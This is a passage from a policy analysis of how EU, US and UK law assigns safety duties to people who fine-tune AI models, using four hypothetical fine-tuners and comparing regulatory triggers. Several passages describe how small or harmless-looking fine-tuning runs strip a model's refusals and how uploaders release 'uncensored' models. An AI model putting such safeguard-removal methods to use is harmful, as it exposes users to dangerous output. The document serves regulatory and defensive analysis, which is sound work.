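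The model assumes that firms either meet the minimum or leave the market, so nobody cheats, and that the fine-tuner can only add safety, whereas real fine-tuning often removes it. Regulation could still backfire if the model allowed for some loss. If fine-tuning first removed 0.1, the same formulas would give a final safety level of 0.4 without regulation and 0.3 with a minimum of 0.3 on the fine-tuner alone. This assumes the loss is known in advance, but in practice a fine-tuner may not know about it.

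The assumption that the developer shares in fine-tuners' revenue matters more, because many developers of open weights receive no share. With no share, the developer in this game spends nothing on safety even without regulation, so a rule for fine-tuners can't make it spend less. The result fits hosted fine-tuning better, because the provider earns fees from its customers' models. The result also assumes that customers pay more for safety, which may be true of a hospital choosing a health assistant but not of someone who wants a model to play a convincing villain.

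Nobody has shown this effect in a real AI market. The model is still a good reason not to start with light duties on fine-tuners alone, particularly where a host could use them as an excuse to cut its own checks.

### Three routes for lawmakers

Williams and colleagues compare regulating fine-tuners directly, regulating developers so that they reduce the risks of modification, and, without new regulation, relying on guidance or tort law, which lets injured people claim damages. Lawmakers can combine these approaches.

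Direct regulation lets an authority act against a dangerous modified model without waiting for the base-model developer. It also gives honest fine-tuners rules to follow. Even a simple registration duty would give the authority more information about who modifies models and how. But the authority would have to supervise far more people, many of whom might ignore the rules because they expected no inspection. Williams and colleagues also worry that the quality of safety cases could suffer if many more firms had to write them, because there might not be enough experts to write them or officials to read them closely.

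Regulating upstream developers involves fewer companies, most of them well funded, and builds on work that some already do. The main weakness is that an authority might be unable to act against a fine-tuner who made a model dangerous after the developer had met all its duties. Developers could also protect themselves by banning useful modifications.

Tort law can cover harms that lawmakers didn't foresee, and it costs nothing to people whose models do no harm. But an injured user of B's assistant would have to show that someone's carelessness caused the injury, while knowing little about how the model worked. Williams and colleagues suggest that a law could help by presuming responsibility in some cases. Contracts can also change whether the developer or the fine-tuner pays.

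Guidance is quick to write and easy to change, and courts may use it when they decide what counts as reasonable care. It would be most useful to people like A, who would test their models if somebody told them how. But many fine-tuners will never read it.

Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance for both developers and fine-tuners now. When governments regulate developers, the rules should require developers to identify which modifications are likely to raise risk too far, and to add safeguards where feasible. Governments should meanwhile watch for harm from modified models and be ready to place narrow duties on some fine-tuners, chosen by a test based on what they changed.

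This order makes sense for the most serious risks, and it avoids the weak downstream rule that Laufer and colleagues warn about. The plan to wait for evidence is less convincing. Because harm is hard to trace to a modification, a government could watch for years and learn little unless incident reports named the model and its parent. B is already selling health advice, so there seems little reason to delay a cheap before-and-after test until there is a well-documented injury.

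### When the developer is abroad or gone

Safety duties on upstream developers are effective only to the extent that a government can enforce them. A European or American authority can threaten the local sales or offices of a Chinese company such as Alibaba, but that threat is weaker when the company gives its weights away.

A developer can also go bankrupt, and research groups break up when their funding ends. The weights stay in use and still reflect any work done before release, such as filtering the training data. But nobody is left to issue warnings, answer questions or publish a corrected version. Nobody pays damages either, so a vanished developer is an extreme case of Shavell's judgment-proof defendant.

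In the example with 1,000 derivatives, tests by the ten most popular fine-tuners prevent $540,000 of harm if the developer has done nothing, compared with $378,000 if it has already added its defence. The case for making popular fine-tuners test is therefore stronger when the developer hasn't acted, but that doesn't mean they should take over all its duties. B can't reconstruct what went into somebody else's training data, so it couldn't meet a duty to guarantee the whole model.

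However, B can choose its supplier. Williams and colleagues suggest advising fine-tuners to use only models whose developers provide technical documentation and accept incident reports. B could follow that advice with little effort by reusing its health data with another base model and repeating its test. C may not have that choice, since a lab reproducing an old experiment needs the model the experiment used.

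Others can do part of the missing developer's work. Anyone with the weights can run harmless trial fine-tunes and publish the results, or build a shared safety patch. A company that hosts the abandoned model and charges for access has revenue and can switch the model off. Control-based liability would give that company some of the developer's responsibility.

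## What does the law now ask of small fine-tuners?

The European Union's AI Act can apply even to a company of five people, because it has separate rules for models and for "systems", the finished products that people use. B trains its model far too little for the model rules to apply, but the system rules depend mainly on what B says its health assistant is for.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

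The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to the "provider", meaning whoever develops the model and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Training the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples took about 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, so it qualifies.

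Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's briefing, points out that the Act doesn't settle who is responsible once somebody fine-tunes a general-purpose AI model. The Commission considers a fine-tuner the provider of the modified model only if the fine-tuning significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk means danger on a scale that could affect the whole EU market, and the Act presumes it in models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is fine-tuning that uses more than a third of the compute used for the original training.

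Fine-tuners who can't find out or estimate that original figure use a third of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP instead, or a third of 10<sup>25</sup> if the base model has systemic risk. The table converts the thresholds into rental costs, at the chip speed and the $2.82 an hour used earlier.

| Base model | Fine-tuning compute that indicates a new provider | Approximate rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| The 8-billion-parameter example | 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | $940,000 |
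| Ordinary model, original compute unknown | 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | $131,000 |
| Systemic-risk model, original compute unknown | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | $13 million |

A could repeat the storytelling run about 330,000 times before reaching the first threshold. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission says that most fine-tuning will fall below it. But the threshold is only an indicator, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* expresses doubt that it will cover changes that use little compute but have large effects. The guidelines aren't binding either, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

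A fine-tuner that crosses the threshold has to document only its modification, including the new training data. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of training content, but these need to cover only the data it added. Releasing the model as free and open source removes the documentation duty but not the other two. These duties are mostly paperwork. A company that spent $940,000 fine-tuning an ordinary model and accidentally destroyed its refusals would have to document how it had trained and tested the model, but these rules wouldn't require it to repair the damage.

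Providers of systemic-risk models have to do much more, including testing for serious risks, reducing them and reporting serious incidents. Releasing the weights doesn't exempt them. Anyone who becomes a provider by modifying such a model takes on these duties too.

In hosted fine-tuning, it may be unclear whether the customer or the host has modified the model. The Commission decides case by case, and control of the weights may be an important factor, which would favour treating the host as the modifier.

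A small company could also become a model's provider without doing much training. Suppose a developer releases a model outside the EU and clearly prohibits its use in the EU, but B builds the assistant on that model and sells the assistant there anyway. The Commission would treat B as the model's provider, however little B had changed the model. B would then apparently have to document a model that somebody else trained, so it should read the licence before choosing a base model.

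The Commission doesn't appear to have revised these guidelines in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), another law firm's note, dates them to 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another. But the Commission's download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), and the document's cover both give 18 July 2025. The rules that Mayer Brown describes also match the 2025 text, so its 2026 dates are probably mistakes.

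The Commission's AI Office, which supervises the model rules, published a new set of answers in 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that, according to these answers, duties can change depending on how extensively a model is modified and on control over the resulting system. The office has mainly held technical discussions with companies so far, and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions fail. It gained the power to fine model providers on 2 August 2026, but providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

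### When purpose matters more than compute

Someone can take on the Act's heaviest duties for systems without training a model. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the official current text, anyone who changes the intended purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. Suppose a recruitment agency writes instructions that make a general chatbot rank job applicants, without changing the model's weights. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software as high-risk, so the agency would become the provider of a high-risk system.

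Putting your own name on a high-risk system has the same effect, as does substantially modifying one that remains high-risk.

B's duties depend on what it sells the assistant to do. An assistant that explains health topics is probably not high-risk. One sold to diagnose illness or choose treatment would probably be a medical device, and the Act treats AI medical devices as high-risk if they need outside certification. If the assistant is not high-risk, B is solely a system provider, as CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes that role. It has the lighter duties for ordinary systems and none of the model duties.

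Mayer Brown reports that, under draft guidance of 19 May 2026, the Commission would determine a system's intended purpose from its instructions, advertisements and technical documents. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would count those uses as intended. One careless sentence on B's website could therefore make B a high-risk provider, and the full quality management system that such providers need could cost far more than the training.

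Article 25 also entitles the new provider to help from the company that first sold the system. That company must hand over enough documentation, explain known limitations and failures, and give technical access for testing, which is much of what a small firm would need. But the original company can avoid this duty with one line in its terms of use clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

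If B started from a bare model rather than a finished system, and its assistant were high-risk, B would need a written agreement with the model's supplier about the information and help B required. Suppliers of open-source tools are exempt from this requirement, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if the weights are free. With only five people, B would probably struggle to negotiate such an agreement with Alibaba.

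### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices.

If a high-risk system is already on the market when its deadline arrives, the rules apply to it only after its design changes significantly, unless it is meant for use by public authorities. That could help B, but B retrains every month and would have to judge whether each new version had changed enough to come under the rules. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European think tank CERRE, argues more generally that AI systems change often and that companies need to work out in advance which changes will bring new duties.

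The Omnibus also extended concessions to "small mid-caps", companies that are too large to meet the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise but have fewer than 750 employees. They can now use a simplified form for technical documentation, which certifiers have to accept. Regulators have to take their size into account when judging their quality management systems. For most breaches, their maximum fine is now the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover, rather than the higher.

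These extensions don't help B, which already had similar concessions as a very small company. B does benefit from the delay, and perhaps from a softer rule on staff training. It now has to support its employees' understanding of AI, but doesn't have to guarantee that any of them reaches a particular level.

Some duties for ordinary systems already apply. Mayer Brown explains that providers must design chatbots so that people know they are talking to AI, unless that is obvious. Providers must also mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that other software can detect. Providers of systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to add these marks.

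### The ban on sexual deepfakes

The EU rule that comes closest to requiring small fine-tuners to check their safeguards is a ban on AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban, described in the European Commission's notice *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), took effect on 2 December 2026 and also covers video and audio.

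The ban applies to systems made for that purpose. It also applies to a system made for something else if three conditions hold:

1. Such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result.
2. Users can get it without significant technical modification.
3. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

A startup might fine-tune an image generator on swimwear photographs, using training data with plenty of bare skin and no refusals. If customers can then upload a stranger's photograph and regularly get a nude picture back, the startup could be breaking the law even though it only wanted to sell swimwear.

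To prevent this, the startup could clean its training data, train the model to refuse such requests, add filters and give people a way to report abuse. The recitals, or explanatory notes, of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), the Omnibus's formal text, mention all of these measures. The safeguards must match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The startup would find that difficult to demonstrate without testing the fine-tuned model.

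Being small does not exempt a developer. The recitals say that what counts as a reasonable correction after someone bypasses the safeguards depends partly on how the developer released the system, including whether it was open-source. A developer who can't recall published weights may therefore have less to do than one who offers a model through a website.

Size does affect the fine. The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, so B, with turnover of €500,000, could be fined at most €35,000. The Omnibus did not extend that lower maximum to small mid-caps for banned practices.

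The phrase "significant technical modification" will matter a great deal to developers of open-weight models. Removing a model's refusals changes its weights but is quick and cheap. If that counts as significant, the original developer isn't responsible for what the altered model produces. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban, and Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that they are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

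### Liability for defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) can give B's injured users compensation, which the AI Act doesn't. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. A company that supplies a defective product has to pay for injuries, including recognised psychological harm, even if it was careful. The injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but a court can presume either if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

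Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it becomes its manufacturer. Where product-safety law sets no test of its own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker didn't foresee in its risk assessment, and creates or increases a hazard. Turning a general chatbot into a health adviser might qualify. In any case, B is the manufacturer of the assistant it sells under its own name.

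Someone who modifies a product can escape liability by proving that the defect lay in a part the modification didn't affect. This defence suits a fine-tuner less well than a mechanic who replaces a car's brakes, because even with LoRA, each of the model's answers depends on both the original weights and the weights LoRA adds.

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. That protects a hobbyist who gives a model away, but not a company that builds the same model into a product and sells it.

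### The United States and the United Kingdom

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost above $100 million. Fine-tuners would have taken on a developer's duties only if they used at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and spent more than $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because he thought that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as the largest ones.

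SB 53, which he signed a year later, doesn't cover small fine-tuners either. Since January 2026, it has applied to developers who use more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model, which would cost roughly $390 million at the rental rate used here. B doesn't become such a developer by downloading a very large model and training it a little further, because B hasn't used that much compute itself. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to those developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

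New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The act is aimed at the same kind of large developer and was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge some state AI laws in court and asked for federal legislation to replace them. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. Even overriding SB 53 and the RAISE Act would change little for A, B, C or D, since neither law covers them.

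State rules about particular uses are more likely to affect a small company. California's SB 243, for instance, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. It has no compute threshold, so it could apply to a startup that ran A's storytelling model as a virtual friend.

Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, as the government introduced it in February 2025, included an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI model designed to generate child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Because the offence covers adapting a model, it could apply to someone who fine-tuned one by training only a small LoRA add-on.

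Honest developers can't test whether an image model will produce such material without risking committing a crime. In November 2025, the British government proposed letting authorised organisations run these tests. A small fine-tuner without authorisation would have to rely on those organisations' tests, or on indirect evidence such as the contents of the training data.

### What A, B, C and D owe

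A has almost no legal duties. The storytelling run is far below the EU's compute threshold, and the Act counts a model as supplied on the market only if this happens as part of a commercial activity, which a hobby usually isn't. The product liability exemption should also cover A if the release is free and open-source. A's position would change if A charged for the model or ran it as a service. The deepfake ban doesn't cover written stories, but it could apply if A moved on to images.

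B already has to tell users that they are talking to AI, mark the assistant's output and help its staff understand AI. It also has to comply with privacy law when it handles health conversations. The AI Act doesn't yet require B to run the $4,097 safety test, and may never require it if B keeps the assistant out of the high-risk category. B still has a financial reason to test, because it can be liable under the new directive for injuries caused by versions it launches after 9 December 2026. Passing a test wouldn't be a defence, but finding a dangerous fault before launch could prevent a claim.

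C has few duties as long as it publishes its checkpoint for research. The AI Act exempts models developed and used only for scientific research, and a free release outside any commercial activity should also fall outside the product liability rules. A hospital that turned the checkpoint into a diagnostic tool would take on the duties itself. If C trained a model on virology papers, the model rules still wouldn't require it to test for dangerous abilities, unless it used enough compute on a systemic-risk model or the Commission decided that the change was significant even with less compute.

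D can publish an uncensored text model without clearly breaking any of the AI laws described here, though doing so may breach the base model's licence. Some image models face stricter rules. If D released a model for undressing real people in photographs, D could try to argue that a free, anonymous upload isn't a commercial activity and so falls outside part of the EU ban. The British offence of adapting a model to produce child abuse images has no exception for hobbyists.

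## Which fine-tuners should carry duties, and by what test?

To make B test its health assistant, or make D answer for an uncensored model, a government would need a trigger, the legal test for whether a duty applies to a particular person or company. Williams and colleagues say a trigger should be a good proxy for risk, easy to measure, hard to game and not too broad.

No simple trigger meets all four criteria. A lawmaker could base the trigger on the compute used for fine-tuning, whether the fine-tuner is in business, how many people use the model, how capable the base model is, what the product is for, or whether the fine-tuner knowingly removed safeguards. The law should cover B, which can afford to test, and D, who weakens safeguards on purpose. A and C can manage a cheap test of whether their models refuse harmful requests, but not much else, so a trigger that gave them a company's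 duties would be too broad.

### Counting compute

A fine-tuner crosses the EU's line by using more than a third of the compute that went into the base model. The European Commission estimates both amounts by the rule used earlier, about six operations per weight per token. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (8 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP

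A third of that is 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup>. If B fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens, it uses

6 × (8 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × 10<sup>7</sup> = 4.8 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP

B is therefore 500,000 times below the line. The number of weights is the same in both sums, so the one-third rule compares only numbers of tokens. B would need to train on 5 trillion tokens to become a provider.

Much smaller runs can severely weaken a model's refusals. Guo and colleagues did this with five passes over 100 harmless examples. At 500 tokens per example, that takes about 1.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, which is 20 million times below the current threshold and costs about five cents on a rented chip. A threshold low enough to include that run would cover nearly everyone who fine-tunes a model, including people whose models became safer. A company that trained the same model on 6 trillion tokens of harmless Finnish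 text would cross the current threshold even if the model's refusals improved.

A better number wouldn't solve this. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) knew of no technique for limiting in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, and doubted that anyone would develop one soon.

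Compute is easier to measure. Fine-tuners can calculate how much they used from the number of weights and training tokens or from the hours of hardware they rented, and the Commission accepts estimates within 30%. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, points out that the base model's compute can be harder to find. Fine-tuners who can't estimate it use a fixed threshold, which is 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP for an ordinary model. This threshold is stricter for larger models. A fine-tuner reaches it after about 700 billion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model, but after about 80 billion with a 70-billion-parameter one.

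Gaming the rule is also fairly easy, because a fine-tuner near the line can stop just short of it.

### The Commission's case for a high threshold

The Commission knows that compute is an imperfect proxy. It chose a high threshold partly because the duties it triggers mostly concern documentation and training data. A run that uses a third of the original compute will probably involve a lot of new data. Copyright holders and companies building on the model may have good reason to ask about that data, but much less reason to ask about A's 10,000 dialogues.

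The European Commission also argues that a high threshold lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without an excessive burden. It wanted conditions that were simple to check because so many people have to check them. It expects the rule to matter more as companies spend more compute on modifying models.

The draft guidelines set a lower threshold for modifiers, at around 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's note *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. Renting that much compute costs about $13,000, compared with $131,000 for the final fixed threshold. Raising the threshold helped companies doing large runs, but A and B would have been thousands of times below the draft threshold too.

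This is a good argument against making A or B write a provider's documentation. It has little bearing on whether B should run a $4,097 safety test, because the Commission chose the threshold for different duties. A government could keep the one-third threshold for documentation and use another criterion for testing.

### Adding a look at the consequences

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose keeping the one-third compute threshold but adding "consequence scanning". The fine-tuner would list how the modified model might fail, then consider how severe and likely each failure is, and how easy it would be to notice. If the scan revealed a major new risk, the fine-tuner would become a provider, however little compute it had used. They think well-chosen industrial data would usually raise no major concern, unlike data full of hate speech.

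Hacker and Holweg's proposal would catch a company that trained a chatbot on an extremist forum, which the compute threshold alone would miss. It helps less with accidents. Someone who hadn't read the research on fine-tuning would see nothing wrong with B's accurate medical data, while someone who had would rate the loss of refusals as severe, fairly likely and hard to notice, and so would flag almost every run. Hacker and Holweg recognise that small runs can do unexpected damage, but B would still need to test its own model to learn whether its run had done any.

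A regulator could directly measure how much fine-tuning changed a model. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe comparing the original and modified models' abilities across many tasks, or comparing their answers question by question. They leave it to policymakers to decide how large a change should count. A measured change in behaviour is probably the best available proxy for risk, but it can't trigger the first test, because the fine-tuner would have to run that test to learn whether it was required. A regulator could still use the result to decide what the fine-tuner has to do next.

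### Commercial activity

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for software and connected devices, bases duties mainly on commercial activity. Under the explanatory notes published with the European Union's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024), free and open-source software counts as commercial only if its maker monetises it. Neither regular updates nor company funding makes a project commercial. A non-profit can charge for its software without being treated as commercial if it spends all its earnings after costs on its non-profit aims.

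The act created a lighter set of duties for "open-source software stewards" because some free software matters a great deal to businesses. Stewards are organisations, such as foundations, that give lasting support to free software meant for commercial use and do much to keep it going. The European Commission says they must have a security policy, cooperate with regulators, and report serious incidents and weaknesses that attackers are already exploiting. They are exempt from the administrative fines that manufacturers can face, which can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, according to BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software*.

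A similar rule for fine-tuned models would treat B as a manufacturer and impose no duties on A. C would also have no duties if it published its checkpoint and did no further work on it. But a foundation could be a steward if it maintained a free medical model that dozens of startups built into their products. As a steward, it would have a duty to collect reports of dangerous answers and publish corrections.

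It is too early to say how well the arrangement works. The reporting duties began in September 2026, and the rest will apply from December 2027 (GitHub, *What the EU's new software legislation means for developers*, 2024). No law had formally defined the steward's role before, and many questions remain about what stewards have to do (Rybczynska, *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act*, 2025).

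Commercial activity is fairly easy to establish, because a business has customers and accounts. Businesses also tend to have money for tests and to be able to withdraw a faulty product. But commercial activity is a weak proxy for danger, because a free model, such as D's, can do as much harm as one that costs €10 a year. A fine-tuner could also give a model away and live on sponsorship, which the software act would probably allow.

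### Users and downloads

The EU's Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms and search engines, imposes its strictest duties on services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Companies must update their user figures at least every six months. The European Commission gives a newly designated service four months to comply, and withdraws the designation if the service stays below 45 million users for a full year. The act exempts small companies from many of its platform duties, unless they run a very large platform (EdLaw). Lawmakers asked for an early review of the threshold so that they could change it if necessary (European Commission, 2025).

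This threshold already covers one AI service, ChatGPT. The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* reports that it had 159 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to March 2026. The Commission designated it a very large search engine on 31 August. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) describes the decision as part of an effort to work out how existing digital rules apply to AI.

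B would need 900 times as many users to qualify. A law on fine-tuned models would need a much lower threshold, perhaps 10,000 users a month. The number of users is a reasonable proxy for part of the risk, though it doesn't measure how bad a faulty answer is. If B's assistant gives a faulty answer to one user in 1,000, that answer reaches 50 people if the assistant has 50,000 users and one person if it has 1,000.

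B can easily count its users because it runs its own service. A can count only downloads, and one download might come from someone who deletes the file or from a company that offers the model to a million people. Download counts are also easy to manipulate. D could keep each count low by uploading the same model under ten names, and someone who disliked A could inflate its count with a script that downloads its model repeatedly.

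### The base model and the area of use

Removing the safeguards from a very capable model can do more damage than removing them from a weak one. Williams and colleagues therefore consider the base model's training compute a possible proxy for risk, although it doesn't measure how a fine-tuner has changed the model. A regulator could make this test very easy to apply by publishing a list of models above a compute threshold. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and another 126 that might be.

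The drawback is that everyone who starts from the same base model gets the same answer. If A, B, C and D all use the 8-billion-parameter model, a threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP covers all four and a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> covers none. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, also creates a loophole. The Commission's method doesn't count the compute used to train the large model, so the small one can gain some of its ability and stay under the threshold. Hacker and Holweg would count such a model as capable unless there was evidence that it wasn't.

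The area of use is more closely tied to the harm, since bad advice can kill someone when it's about blood thinners but not when it's about the plot of a story. This trigger would cover B if the list of sensitive uses included health advice. But any list has gaps. Hacker and Holweg point out that housing and car insurance decisions aren't on the EU's high-risk list, though a model fine-tuned on skewed data could discriminate in both.

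A published model may also have no particular use. CERRE notes that the intended purpose of general-purpose AI can be hard to identify. C's checkpoint could end up in a hospital or a video game, and D could label a model "for entertainment only". A law could instead cover anyone who fine-tunes on material about chemical or biological weapons. Williams and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to separate that material cleanly from general biology, so a lab studying a childhood vaccine might not know whether the law covered it.

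### Knowing removal of safeguards

Of the six, only the duty triggered by knowingly removing safeguards is aimed directly at D. It fits the risk of deliberate misuse well and exempts people who don't know that their training did any harm.

It is now often easy to tell when someone has done this, because the uploader puts "uncensored" in the model's name. Uploaders would stop doing so if the name brought legal duties. D could also fine-tune on harmless-looking role-play, as Qi and colleagues did to break GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, and claim to be a hobbyist like A. An investigator would have to find D before looking for messages that might prove what D wanted.

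Some people remove refusals for good reasons. B might teach its assistant to answer a parent's question about the signs of an overdose, which the base model refused to discuss. This deliberately changes the safeguards and makes the product better. A researcher might remove a model's refusals to find out how dangerous it could become, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss. The law would have to distinguish these changes from D's, most likely based on which other requests the model now answers.

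### How the triggers treat A, B, C and D

The table assumes that all four fine-tune the same 8-billion-parameter model. The limit of 10,000 users or downloads is invented, and the area-of-use trigger covers any product that gives health advice.

| Trigger | A: hobbyist | B: health startup | C: university lab | D: removes safeguards | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over a third of the base model's compute | No | No | No | No | Misses B and D |
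| Commercial activity | No | Yes | No | No | Misses D |
| Over 10,000 users or downloads a month | Only if popular | Yes | Unlikely | Only if popular | Misses D until the model spreads |
| Base model above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Catches A and C too |
| Base model above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | No | No | No | No | Misses B and D |
| Health advice | No | Yes | No | No | Misses D |
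| Knowing removal of safeguards | No | No | No | Yes | Misses B |

No single test in the table covers B and D while exempting A and C. Combining commercial activity and knowing removal would, and the two tests need not lead to the same duties. B could have to test its assistant before launch, while D could have to justify publishing the model at all.

Commercial activity is still a broad trigger. It would cover a bakery that sold a fine-tuned recipe assistant to twelve people. That breadth is tolerable if the duty is one cheap test of whether the model refuses harmful requests, but not if it is a full quality management system.

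### The scope test of Williams and colleagues

Williams and colleagues also combine triggers, in three questions:

1. Does the law already regulate the base model? If not, the fine-tuner has no duties.
2. Has the fine-tuner intentionally or knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards? If so, the duties apply.
3. If not, does the fine-tuner have some other reason to believe that the risk could now be unacceptable? If so, the duties apply too.

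To help decide which fine-tuners should carry duties, a regulator could list warning signs. These could include a statement from the base model's developer that this kind of modification is dangerous, a large improvement at tasks in a high-risk field, or heavy use of compute in fine-tuning. One suggested starting point for the compute cutoff is 10% of the threshold at which the law begins to regulate base models. If that threshold were 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the cutoff would be 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or about $3.9 million in chip rental.

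A fine-tuner covered by the law would have to register, describe its changes and explain the model's purpose. It would also have to show that the risk hadn't risen to an unacceptable level, or that it had dealt with it, perhaps by adding safeguards or running the model only in a restricted setting.

The test is narrow enough for a regulator to enforce, and its mixture of specific and general questions makes it harder to game than a single number. The test also keeps base-model developers responsible for their part. Williams and colleagues admit that fine-tuners may not be able to measure their compute accurately, in which case the amount of data might be used instead. They also admit that the general questions leave fine-tuners to judge their own risk, which is hard for a company with no safety specialist.

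A more serious problem is that the word "knowingly" gives companies a reason not to test their models. Suppose B tests its assistant, finds that it answers 45 of 100 harmful requests, and launches it anyway. B has knowingly weakened the safeguards and has to register. If B skips the test, it can truthfully say that it didn't know, and the duties may never apply. The simplest remedy would be to treat a company as knowing whatever a basic test before and after fine-tuning would have shown.

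The first question could also exclude nearly everyone. If the law regulates only base models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the 8-billion-parameter model falls outside it, and so do all four fine-tuners. That may be sensible for a law about catastrophic risks. Williams and colleagues would consider exempting changes to a model whose developer had shown that it couldn't pose an unacceptable risk even without its safeguards. But such a model could still give harmful health advice, and a government worried about that would need a separate rule for products like B's, whatever the size of the model.

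### Duties that grow in stages

Regulators in other industries already ask for more evidence for more serious changes. In an appendix, Williams and colleagues describe how drug companies in Europe and Britain must notify regulators of minor changes to a medicine, but need approval before making major ones. In aviation, a company that wants to fit new wingtips to an approved aircraft must show that the whole aircraft remains safe.

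The aviation rule suits fine-tuning because B's health data can damage answers that have nothing to do with health. Sorting changes by size works poorly, though, since a hundred harmless examples can do more damage than a much longer training run. The stages for fine-tuners should therefore depend on who supplies the model, how many people rely on it and the test results.

Someone who publishes a free model could at first get official advice on testing and have only one legal duty, to name the base model. A company selling to the public would have to compare its model with the base model in tests before launch. Once a health product had 10,000 users, the company could also be required to test it regularly, report incidents and have a doctor review it. If refusals fell sharply, the company would have to repair the model, restrict it or explain why the change was harmless.

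B's costs show why the number of users should matter. A year of monthly tests and one doctor's review costs B about 50 cents per user, but would cost $2.50 per user if B had 10,000 users and $25 if it had 1,000. Fine-tuners should have to run the pre-launch test however few users they have, because the first thousand need protection too.

Every stage gives companies a reason to stay just below it. B could split its assistant into one app for adults and another for parents, each with 9,000 users. The law could prevent this by adding up the users of all of a company's products that use the same model. A company that outgrew a stage would also need time to adjust. Under the Digital Services Act, a company that becomes too big for the small-company exemption usually gets twelve months. That is far too long for a test that takes five working days, but might be reasonable for hiring someone to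 handle incident reports.

### When a model becomes popular after release

Suppose A uploads the storytelling model in January, and 30 people download it. In March a popular video recommends it, and by April it has had 200,000 downloads. A legal test applied only on the day of release would not account for this growth. But requiring every uploader to prepare for it would burden hundreds of thousands of people whose models nobody uses.

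The platform law accounts for growth by recounting users every few months, but it acts slowly. ChatGPT's user figures covered the period up to March 2026, the designation came at the end of August, and the four months for compliance run until the end of December. In that time, people could download A's model, talk to it for months and lose interest. A rule for models would have to use monthly downloads and give notice within days. Lifetime downloads never fall, so a rule based on them would leave A with duties years after everyone had stopped using the model.

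In an evening, A could then run a basic test and, if the model had lost its refusals, add a warning to the model card and upload a repaired version. But A couldn't recall the 200,000 copies, some of which might already be running inside other people's apps. A would have done better to run the test in January, which is a good reason to make it easy enough that hobbyists run it without a legal duty.

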